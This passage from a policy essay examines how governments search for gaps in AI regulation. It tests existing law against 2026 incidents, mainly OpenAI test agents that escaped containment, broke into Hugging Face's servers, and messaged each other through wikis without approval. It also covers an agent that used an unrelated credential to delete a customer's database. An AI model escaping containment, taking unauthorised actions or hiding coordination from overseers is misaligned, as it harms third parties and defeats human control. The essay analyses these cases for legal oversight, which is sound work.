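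In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) looked for the opposite problem, asking the public to name federal laws and rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. In some respects its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a better search tool than M-21-06. OSTP went to people outside government, covered every sector at once, and asked for the exact rule with a legal citation. It also explained that many rules assume a human makes each decision, supervises the work and bears the liability, and it sorted the resulting problems into five kinds, from unclear rules to statutes that cannot accommodate an AI system at all.

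Rules that assume a human is involved can also leave gaps. A rule that requires a human supervisor obstructs a company that wants to run a system without one, but a rule that punishes only a person who intended the harm may not apply when software causes it. A list of federal rules that assume a human is involved would therefore help find both obstacles and gaps. OSTP asked only about obstacles, and the companies most likely to reply had good reason to report rules that cost them money but little reason to report rules that did not apply to them.

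The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, alongside industry-led standards. Congress would also stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when other people break the law with their models. The argument is that existing regulators know their subjects and that fifty sets of state rules would burden companies. But developing a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. The framework comes closest to covering it by recommending that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models and plan for the concerns they raise.

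An executive order in June dealt with those models more directly. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme, due by 1 August, for developers to engage with the government before they release a model. The order also told the Attorney General to give priority to enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Congressional Research Service analysts warn in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow or the reviews are too short to find the risks.

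*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. The commission's powers over competition and consumer protection apply to most industries, so their joint leadership might suit a search for gaps if the president wanted one.

### Counting the gaps that scholars describe

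Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher in AI governance, looked for gaps in American law by reviewing academic literature rather than asking regulators. Gutierrez searched four databases, found 5,240 candidate articles and kept the 241 that were relevant. From these, Gutierrez identified 50 gaps that AI had caused or would cause, and sorted them using a scheme adapted from Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor who studies how law responds to new technology. Gutierrez summarised the gaps in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*

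| Category | What goes wrong | Gaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | AI creates behaviour that needs its own government response | 6 | 12% | The FDA's trials do not suit a diagnostic system that keeps learning |
| Obsolescence | AI makes a rule irrelevant or unenforceable | 10 | 20% | California's insurance discount for safe drivers means little if the car drives itself |
| Targeting | A rule covers AI when it should not, or fails to when it should | 13 | 26% | Colorado's drunk-driving law may apply to a passenger in a fully autonomous car |
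| Uncertainty | Nobody is sure whether or how a rule applies | 21 | 42% | Officials and scholars disagree about which weapons count as autonomous |

Because so few gaps were novel, Gutierrez concluded that American law was fairly well suited to AI and that governments could mostly adapt the rules they had. The 12 percent figure can't show that today's AI needs few new laws, because the articles date from 1976 to February 2018 and the sample therefore ends more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. It includes plenty about self-driving cars and medical software, but it could hardly include the problems of general-purpose models, or of agents that work across other companies' websites. Gutierrez did caution that the conclusion might not hold for future uses of AI.

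The percentages also count every gap equally, whether it is an outdated insurance discount or the confusion over autonomous weapons. Because there are only six novel gaps, reclassifying three of the uncertain ones as novel would raise that category's share from 12 to 18 percent. The source of the list probably matters too. Legal scholars tend to write about how a known law applies to a new case, which favours uncertainty and targeting, and a harm that no law covers gives them less to analyse.

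An uncertain gap may also be no easier to close than a novel one. The US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons in 2012, but according to Gutierrez, disagreement over what qualifies has hampered international efforts to control them. A regulator can settle the uncertainty only if it has the authority to interpret the rule and some reason to do so. The four categories describe how a rule fails, but not whether anyone is responsible for fixing it. Even in the main example of novelty, the FDA is clearly responsible.

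The review is still good evidence that most of the problems scholars had noticed before 2018 involved existing rules. Someone who read the statutes carefully with AI in mind could have found many of these problems, which is a point in favour of perimeter reviews.

### Australia's test for new rules

In *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), Australia's Productivity Commission, which independently advises the government on economic policy, proposed a way to decide when AI needs new regulation. Officials first identify how people use AI now or soon will, then judge whether that use makes serious harm more likely. They work out who in the supply chain can influence the risk, and only then check whether existing law deals with it. If it does not, they should try to clarify or amend existing rules. They should create a new rule only if that fails and the benefits would exceed the costs.

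The comparison in the test amounts to a subtraction:

added risk = (probability × scale of harm with AI) − (probability × scale of harm without AI)

Suppose human drivers would cause ten serious crashes over the same distance in which self-driving cars would cause six. The added risk is minus four crashes, so the self-driving cars are an improvement. A regulator that compared them with a world without crashes might still ban them. The Commission makes the same argument about a diagnostic tool in a rural area that is short of doctors.

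This method works well when AI takes over a job that people already do. It is harder to apply to an agent that does something nobody asked for. If an agent breaks into a computer while working on a routine task, officials could compare it with an employee doing the same task, who would almost never do that, or with human hackers, who often do. The answer depends heavily on the comparison, and the Commission gives no rule for choosing one.

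One of the Commission's own examples shows how a harm can seem covered when it is only partly covered. European lawmakers worried about AI that plays inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers on the road for too long. The Commission replied that this use would be illegal in Australia, which already limits truck drivers' hours. But those limits apply mainly to drivers and the businesses that run the trucks. The company that designed the sounds might face no penalty, even though the Commission's test is supposed to identify the parties that can influence a risk, and the company is one of them.

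The Commission also advised patience in regulating general-purpose models, because rules based on guesses about future uses are likely to be too broad. Waiting does little damage if the harm appears gradually and victims can get compensation, but the harm from private derivatives in the United States came suddenly and on a huge scale.

Australian authorities have since reviewed several fields. In October 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates financial services, reported on 624 uses of AI at 23 firms, including banks and insurers. Nearly half the firms had no policy on fairness to consumers or bias in AI. The regulator examined firms' practices as well as the law, and mainly found a gap between the firms' use of AI and their own controls.

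In July 2025, Australia's medicines and devices regulator reported that its legislation mostly suited medical software, though some definitions needed clarifying. A Treasury review of consumer law reached a similar view in October. In December, the government decided to rely on existing laws for now, and the Productivity Commission recommended completing reviews of existing law before considering rules specific to AI.

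These reviews may well be right about their own fields, but a regulator checking whether its law works in its own field is unlikely to discover a problem outside it. Together, the reviews show that several Australian laws can be applied effectively to AI, but they provide much less evidence about problems that fall between those laws.

### Britain's central function

Britain came closest to giving someone the job of finding risks outside every regulator's remit. In a March 2023 white paper, the government rejected a single AI regulator and proposed that existing regulators apply five common principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own remits. Because some risks might fall between those remits, it also proposed a set of central functions. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, look ahead for new ones and identify those that no regulator adequately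 covered. They could have added a risk to the register without having legal power over it.

In February 2024 the government announced that it had begun building this central function inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It asked the main regulators to publish their approach to AI by the end of April, including the risks in the areas they regulated. Most of them did, a much better response than OMB got in 2021. But each regulator again described its own area, so the search for gaps depended on the central team.

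The government planned to consult on its risk register later in 2024, but lost the general election that July. It does not appear to have published the register. In January 2025 the new government adopted an AI action plan that proposed a different yearly report, in which regulators would explain how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in their sectors. Like OSTP's request in Washington eight months later, the proposal gave regulators a reason to look for obstacles to innovation.

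The central function was based on a policy paper, not a statute. This helped the government start quickly, but it also meant ministers could let the function lapse without asking Parliament. The FCA's perimeter report, by comparison, has continued under several governments.

### Comparing the law with the technology

Researchers have recently tried to make the search more systematic by describing the technology separately and then checking the law against it. *A Preliminary Investigation of a Methodology for Technically Informed Drafting and Revision*, a paper by Cristiano and Angelini for an Italian cybersecurity conference in February 2026, describes two "planes". The technology plane contains practices for controlling a system, such as policies, procedures, documentation and tests. The regulatory plane contains the principles, articles, exceptions and annexes of a law. Software then helps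 to match items on the two planes by meaning.

The comparison produces four areas. Take a law that requires effective human oversight of an AI system. If engineers have an established way to provide oversight and check that it works, the law and the technology are aligned. If the requirement is too vague to implement or verify, Cristiano and Angelini call it underregulation. If it requires more control than current technology can deliver, they call it overregulation. The fourth area, needed regulation, covers things a law must contain for legal reasons regardless of technical practice, such as rules on who is accountable.

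They tried the method on the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. A program grouped passages by topic, an openly available language model helped represent the two planes, and two human experts reconciled the results and identified gaps. This makes a long law easier to check, and other researchers could repeat much of the work, but two experts are too few to show whether others would find the same gaps.

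The method's larger weakness is on the technical side. Cristiano and Angelini want to capture a technology's risks, but they build the technology plane largely from practices that people already use to govern it. A danger that nobody has learned to control could therefore be missing from both planes and produce no mismatch. The label "overregulation" is also questionable, because a law that requires more control than anyone can currently provide may be a mistake or a deliberate way to keep a product off the market until somebody can make it safe.

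*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra), a book released in October 2026, divides an AI agent into a loop of eight layers and scores legal regimes from 0 to 3 for their reach over each one. For example, an agent that books business travel draws on company records (source data), finds the relevant travel policy (retrieval and context) and runs a language model (model and inference). It stores the traveller's preferences (memory and state), plans the trip (agent reasoning) and connects to an airline's website (tools and external systems). Then it buys a ticket (decision and action), and the receipt goes back into the company's records (feedback and new data).

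The row below shows how such scoring works, using invented scores for an imaginary data protection law. The scores do not come from the book. A 0 means that the law does not reach the layer, and a 3 means that it governs the layer fully.

| Records | Search | Model | Memory | Planning | Tools | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This imaginary law is strong on personal records and weak on what the agent does with an airline's website. A reviewer can't identify a gap from one row, because another law may cover the weak layers. They have to add rows for the other laws and look for a layer where every score is low. Adding up the scores in a row would be a mistake, because full control over the records does nothing to stop a harmful purchase.

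Scoring by layer has an advantage over OMB's questionnaire because the columns are based on how an agent works, so a layer stays in the table even if no law covers it. The scores still depend on judgement, and a law can cover a layer on paper with no regulator to enforce it there. A failure can also start in one layer and spread to others, which Darapaneni and colleagues call a "cross-layer cascade". For example, a tampered document might lead an agent to take a harmful action. Separate laws might cover the document and the action reasonably well, while nobody is responsible for how one leads to the other.

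### Risks with no author

The collapse of Synapse offers a rough test of these methods, because the regulatory gap it exposed is now well understood. If a questionnaire like OMB's had gone to the banking, securities and consumer agencies, each could have described its own powers correctly without mentioning the ledger that Synapse kept. A literature review would have found the problem only if a scholar had already written about it. A table of layers would probably have done better, since the ledger would have had its own column, with low scores in every row. But someone would first have had to map the whole arrangement, which was not any agency's job.

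Most searches for gaps in AI oversight begin with existing statutes or each regulator's remit, so officials write about the risks they already oversee and miss those that no regulator covers. It would have taken OMB almost no effort to add a sixth field to its template for harms that an agency had seen but could not address. The FCA's experience suggests that a regulator will list such harms if it has to publish the list regularly and might gain new powers by doing so. Even then, the list would leave out harms that never reach a regulator because the people affected don't know where to complain.

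## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 reveal about existing law?

In 2026, AI agents built by several leading companies got into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. The incidents seem to have done little lasting damage, but they gave officials real events to compare with the statutes, which questionnaires and literature reviews had not. Several laws came close to covering what happened, but none clearly did.

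### What the agents did

In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in its systems. On the 16th, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire break-in. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered the public models. The company did not know whose agents they were.

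Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had relaxed its models' usual refusals to test how well they could exploit security weaknesses. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They also used four accounts on four other services, with login details that anyone could have found online.

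OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller account. OpenAI had meant many of the agents to work separately, but since May they had been leaving each other messages on an internal system. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. Staff who handled an outage on that system in early July did not understand the messages, and OpenAI restarted its security tests. Within days the agents were running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and had obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

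The test was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

Outsiders found other incidents. In late August Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the web for traces of unauthorised agents. They told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). A spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so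 did not belong in the report on that incident.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI's agents used the wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI did not disclose either incident until outsiders had uncovered it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data without permission on 12 more websites.

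Other developers had similar trouble. PBS reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems. *Media Monitor* reports four, all during cybersecurity exercises, and says Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own incident report. The Hugging Face break-in is a good test case for the law because both sides have described it in detail.

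### A break-in without a burglar

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue later told CNN that the attack was a crime.

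Both remarks make sense in everyday speech, but a prosecutor needs a person with a guilty mind. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended to run the test, not to enter Hugging Face's computers, and the agents are not legal persons. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that the act would have been a crime if a person had done it or if anyone at OpenAI had intended it, but that neither was the case.

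The same post reasonably raises the possibility of criminal recklessness, because OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour. But the statute makes that charge hard to support. A person who recklessly causes damage can be guilty only if they first accessed the computer intentionally, so recklessness does not replace the missing intent.

While it was working, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", and it carried on. From a human employee, such a note would be strong evidence of knowledge. American law can also hold a company criminally responsible for what an employee does on the job if it is done at least partly for the company's benefit. A prosecutor might therefore argue that an agent should count as an employee, but a court would then have to take the large step of accepting that software can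 have a guilty mind. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, stresses that nobody had instructed the models to attack Hugging Face. It says they pursued their original objective by methods that OpenAI had not anticipated in its testing framework.

The wiki is an even harder case. The site invites anyone to edit it, so it is unclear whether the agents lacked authorisation.

Computer-crime law works better when a person directs the agent, the situation President Trump's June order asked prosecutors to focus on. Even then, the person may not have asked for what the agent did. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user may never have thought about how the agent would get the place.

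### Laws that wait for a disaster

California, New York and Illinois have laws written for advanced AI that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, these are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the $100 million worth of computing power that Delangue asked OpenAI for afterward would be a tenth of the threshold even if it measured the damage. The deception clause comes closer to applying, because the agents used channels that OpenAI had not approved and got around controls meant to isolate them. But getting past a barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it, and the deception must also make a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement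 first, since it holds the records. MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents.

High reporting thresholds have a purpose, because models misbehave constantly in testing and an agency that received a report each time would learn little. But these thresholds mostly measure harm that has already happened. A near miss, meaning an incident that did little harm but shows how serious harm could occur, falls below them almost by definition. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events would qualify, and that the recent incidents show the law is not ready.

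A bill in Congress has lower thresholds but a different gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require developers to report events such as 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion is understandable, since red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults. But the agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill would probably not have required a report on the incident its sponsors cited. In fairness to the sponsors, the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

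The thresholds also limit what officials can find out. *Media Monitor* reports that governments have no authority under existing AI laws to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour, but it restricted their access, limited the length of the investigation and kept the final say over publication. In a September letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the auditors had received data on only one week. One week of data could not have covered both the wiki activity in May and the break-in in July.

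Most state AI laws do not require an outside audit. Illinois will require one every year, starting in 2028. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and broader incident reporting, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, is narrower. MIT Technology Review attributes the present laws to intense lobbying by the industry.

### Europe's research exemption

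The European Commission can act before a catastrophe happens. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to follow rules on transparency and reducing risk. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has had the power to investigate, and fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

The difficulty is that the agents at OpenAI did their harm from inside the laboratory, and the Act exempts research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The reasoning is that experiments should not need a regulator's approval, and that a model can do little harm before release.

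How far the exemption protects OpenAI may depend on the model. The research model carried out most of the break-in, and the exemption fits it quite well because OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to describe as research because it was already on sale. Agents running on it repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The Commission might also argue that the test took place in real-world conditions once the agents reached somebody else's servers. OpenAI could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials, not to a laboratory test that escaped containment, and that seems the more natural reading.

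The Next Web reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act reached them. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. It may not need to win that argument, because it could instead treat the escape as evidence that a company assessed its risks badly.

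The newest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026), relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission says it has "only sent requests for information" and is still assessing the replies. An investigation would at least produce an official view of where the exemption ends, which no American proceeding is likely to do soon.

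OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an abandoned wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued more broadly in July that European rules on cybersecurity and AI only partly address autonomous cyber operations.

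### Personal data, consumers and products

Older laws apply to AI companies as they do to anyone else, and regulators have turned to them first. But each law protects something specific, and the agents in these incidents sought something else.

Data protection law covers information about people and places many of its duties on the organisation that held the information. After the break-in, Hugging Face had to work out whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data, and to tell those affected. If the intruder had, a regulator might well have asked what right OpenAI had to collect that data, and blaming an agent would have been a poor defence. But the agents wanted the solutions to a security test, which are not personal data. If they had taken nothing else, a data protection authority would have had very little to investigate, however alarming their methods.

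Consumer protection law is attractive because it is looser. Alabama, California, and a coalition of Montana and 15 other states are each demanding information from OpenAI on whether its practices broke state consumer law. Wilf-Townsend of Georgetown University, quoted in MLex (2026), calls these statutes "most flexible" when state attorneys general use them, since attorneys general can pursue broad violations without tying them to a specific customer. Alabama's law ends with a clause covering "any other unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive act or practice" in trade. In August, *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* (Miller, 2026) described officials using privacy and consumer laws in much this way, while the Trump administration pressured AI companies through export controls.

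The consumer statutes are flexible, but legislators wrote them to catch companies that cheat their customers. Hugging Face was not a customer OpenAI had cheated, so an attorney general would presumably have to show that OpenAI had misled the public about how safely it worked. The case would then be about OpenAI's public claims rather than its weak containment. The consumer statutes do let states demand documents, which their AI laws do not, and this may be the main reason states are using them.

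A product liability claim would depend on whether the model was defective. Sellers of defective products generally have to pay for injuries even without proof that they were careless, which would help a victim who cannot see inside an AI company. But OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone. Senator Josh Hawley has called for AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*) and has opened a Senate investigation.

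These laws are more useful when an agent is already on the market. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) describes an April incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from the company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its login details. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held PocketOS's live database. The case involved a product, a customer and an obvious loss. At least four companies might share the blame: Anthropic, Cursor, the cloud provider and PocketOS itself, which had put the agent to work.

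### Who sues?

If no regulator has clear authority, the victim can still go to court. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told MIT Technology Review that there are plausible grounds for a negligence claim because OpenAI should have used a stronger test environment and watched it more closely. OpenAI's August report supports that claim, since it disclosed that staff had seen agents reach the internet against the rules in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI would probably reply that it had isolated the test and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. American courts are also often reluctant to award damages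 between strangers for purely financial loss, which is most of what Hugging Face seems to have suffered.

Negligence leaves some harm uncompensated even when the law works perfectly. Suppose a stronger test environment would cost $3 million and would cut the chance of a $50 million break-in from 12 percent to 2 percent. (The figures are invented.) The expected saving is

(0.12 − 0.02) × $50 million = $5 million

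so a developer that refuses to spend the $3 million is careless and should pay for the break-in. A developer that does spend it has taken reasonable care. If the unlucky 2 percent happens anyway, the victim bears the whole $50 million. Under strict liability the developer would pay in both cases. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders. Axios describes the choice between the two standards as a core dispute.

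California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, thinks the law assumes too simple a chain, in which one company builds a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. That assumption would be a problem in the PocketOS case, where nobody could blame the software but the companies could still blame each other. It hardly matters in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI built the models, ran them and set the task. AB 316 only removes a defence, so a plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness.

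However, there is no plaintiff. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, and Delangue cited a lack of resources. The company also has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which gave it access to models for cyber defence and worked with it on the investigation. If Hugging Face did sue and win, other potential victims would benefit from the precedent without paying for the case. The people who run a little-used wiki have even less reason to go to court.

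### Does existing law suffice?

British regulators have given the most confident answer. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said that existing law applies to AI agents and that an agent's autonomy does not excuse anyone. On 30 October the ICO repeated this position in a joint statement with the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A joint letter followed in November.

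There are good reasons for this position. Courts have long held people responsible for things that cannot be responsible themselves, such as machines and animals, by asking who kept them and what care that person took. If a company could escape responsibility by pointing to its agent's independence, it would have a reason to supervise its agents less. The position also gives businesses a clear warning now, while a statute could take years. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird's advice to clients, warned nine days after OpenAI's disclosure that existing laws may apply to companies that deploy or oversee risky AI tools.

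The Hugging Face case gives this side some support, because OpenAI never claimed that someone else was responsible for the agents. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) treats the case as a success for corporate liability but warns that the same approach does not cover agents with no owner. For five days in July, Hugging Face was in much the same position as the victim of an ownerless agent, because it knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

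Most of those who think the law was not ready do not dispute that companies are responsible for their agents. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make developers answer for what their systems do, although Weil also sees a plausible negligence claim under current law. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear answer in August, and in December *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argued that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that develop the models. *They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) takes the middle view that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make but has more trouble once delegation becomes loss of control.

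Their best argument is that responsibility means nothing until someone learns of the incident, obtains the evidence and has a reason to act on it. Outsiders found the wiki activity about three months later, by searching the web. Investigators saw only the evidence about the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI agreed to show them, and the victim did not sue. A rule that autonomy is no excuse is useful only when a company has to explain its conduct to someone.

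The two sides are partly answering different questions. The regulators are probably right about who is responsible when an agent causes harm that their laws cover. But the laws on data protection, financial services, competition, consumer protection and communications do not clearly cover how a developer contains an unreleased model during a test. Four regulators can each be right that their own rules apply and still leave a gap, much as the agencies around Synapse did.

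### What kind of gap each law leaves

Sorting the failures by the five kinds of gap, from missing authority to missing information, shows how little they have in common.

| Body of law | Where it stops in the Hugging Face case | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | No person intended the break-in | Authority leaves out the actor |
| State AI laws | Too little harm, and doubtful deception | Threshold |
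| EU AI Act | The research exemption may protect an unreleased model | Authority leaves out the setting |
| Data protection | The agents sought test answers, not personal data | Authority leaves out the setting |
| Consumer protection | Several states ask about customers, and none oversees the testing | Shared responsibility |
| Product liability | OpenAI had not sold the research model | Authority leaves out the setting |
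| Civil suits | The victim has little reason to sue | Closest to shared responsibility |
| US federal regulation | No regulator oversees a developer's internal tests | No authority |

Some of these labels are debatable. A civil court is not a regulator, and I would compare the two only on incentives, since the victim pays for a lawsuit that mostly benefits others. The EU entry could drop out if the Commission's view prevails. Consumer protection could equally count as a case where existing authority does not cover the setting, but the number of separate inquiries suggests that no single body considers the matter its responsibility.

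Missing information has no row of its own because it affects nearly all of them. The state thresholds determine what developers must report, and therefore what officials hear about. Lower thresholds would not necessarily help. The House bill would cut the damage figure from $1 billion to $100 million, but the agents' thousands of messages on the German wiki would still have gone unreported, because they probably cost almost nothing to clean up.

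## Would the financial methods have found the AI agent gap?

The financial methods could have found part of the gap before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but only if a regulator had applied them to what developers do inside their own laboratories. A fair test assumes that the regulator started looking at the end of April 2026, a few weeks before the agents began leaving each other messages, and used only public documents. By then, companies were already selling agents that could run code and spend money, and researchers had described several ways agents might go wrong.

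British regulators had just tried something similar in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March. It came from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of the ICO, the FCA, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Their experts worked through scenarios with different levels of agent ability and use, and asked companies, academics and civil society groups for their views. The four regulators agreed that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes", and called agents that run with little human help "still largely theoretical". The paper covered only risks that they were "mandated and best placed to address". That limit was sensible for a joint paper, but it excluded any risk outside all four remits.

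### Searching the statutes

A perimeter review compares conduct with the law, so its findings depend heavily on how the conduct is described. If a reviewer in April had written, "A criminal uses an AI agent to break into a company," they would have seen that computer-crime law covers it and moved on. "A shop's agent leaks its customers' records" would have led just as quickly to data protection law. A much more useful description would have been, "During a developer's internal test, an unreleased model breaks into a stranger's servers, although nobody told it to." A competent lawyer could have used that sentence to find most of the gaps that lawyers found after July, because hacking law requires a person's intent, European law exempts research, and the American state laws do not apply until a catastrophe occurs.

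The elements of that sentence had already been published. OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour, and the DRCF had warned that more capable agents might act on their own, "bypassing technical constraints". It treated this as a question of which organisation would be responsible, which its members could mostly answer from existing law. So people had more or less imagined the conduct, but nobody whose job was to search the statutes had described it in enough detail. The details that put the break-in beyond so many laws (nobody intended it, the model was not a product, and it happened during a test) are also ones a reviewer would naturally leave out.

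A review like the FCA's would also have been at a disadvantage, because the FCA starts with harm that it comes across in its ordinary work, and before July hardly any harm of this kind had reached a regulator. The nearest cases were accidents with a company's own agents, such as the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April, and those look like disputes between a customer and its suppliers.

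A review can also record a risk as covered when the regulator could do little about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British rules on online content, data protection and finance, along with the EU AI Act. All of these regimes assume that the regulated firm can foresee and control its risks. With agents, other companies hold much of the knowledge needed to do so. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when the products of several suppliers interact, so no company knows about them until the system is running.

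A reviewer who asked whether the FCA covers a bank's AI agents would therefore correctly answer yes, but would miss that the bank may be unable to comply with the rules. Reed and colleagues point out that the FCA's own Mills Review of AI in retail finance acknowledged a possible gap here.

### Watching for moves towards lighter rules

Migration tracking looks for firms that choose lighter oversight. An AI developer can do this by keeping a model internal instead of selling it, describing its work on the model as research, or doing the work in a country with weaker rules. It can also release a system before stricter rules take effect. EU lawmakers agreed by May 2026 to postpone the toughest duties on high-risk AI systems, in some cases until 2028, and Paech notes that systems already in use before the new deadlines will be exempt. A regulator could count monthly releases and look for a rush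 just before each deadline.

Keeping a model internal is the most important of these moves and the hardest to see. No developer has to report which models it runs internally, for how long or for what purpose, so a regulator would need new data even to begin. One simple measure would be

internal share = agent hours on unreleased models ÷ all agent hours

Suppose a developer's agents worked 2 million hours in a quarter, 500,000 of them on unreleased models. The internal share is 25 percent. If it rose to 60 percent a year later, the regulator would have a reason to ask why. (The numbers are invented.)

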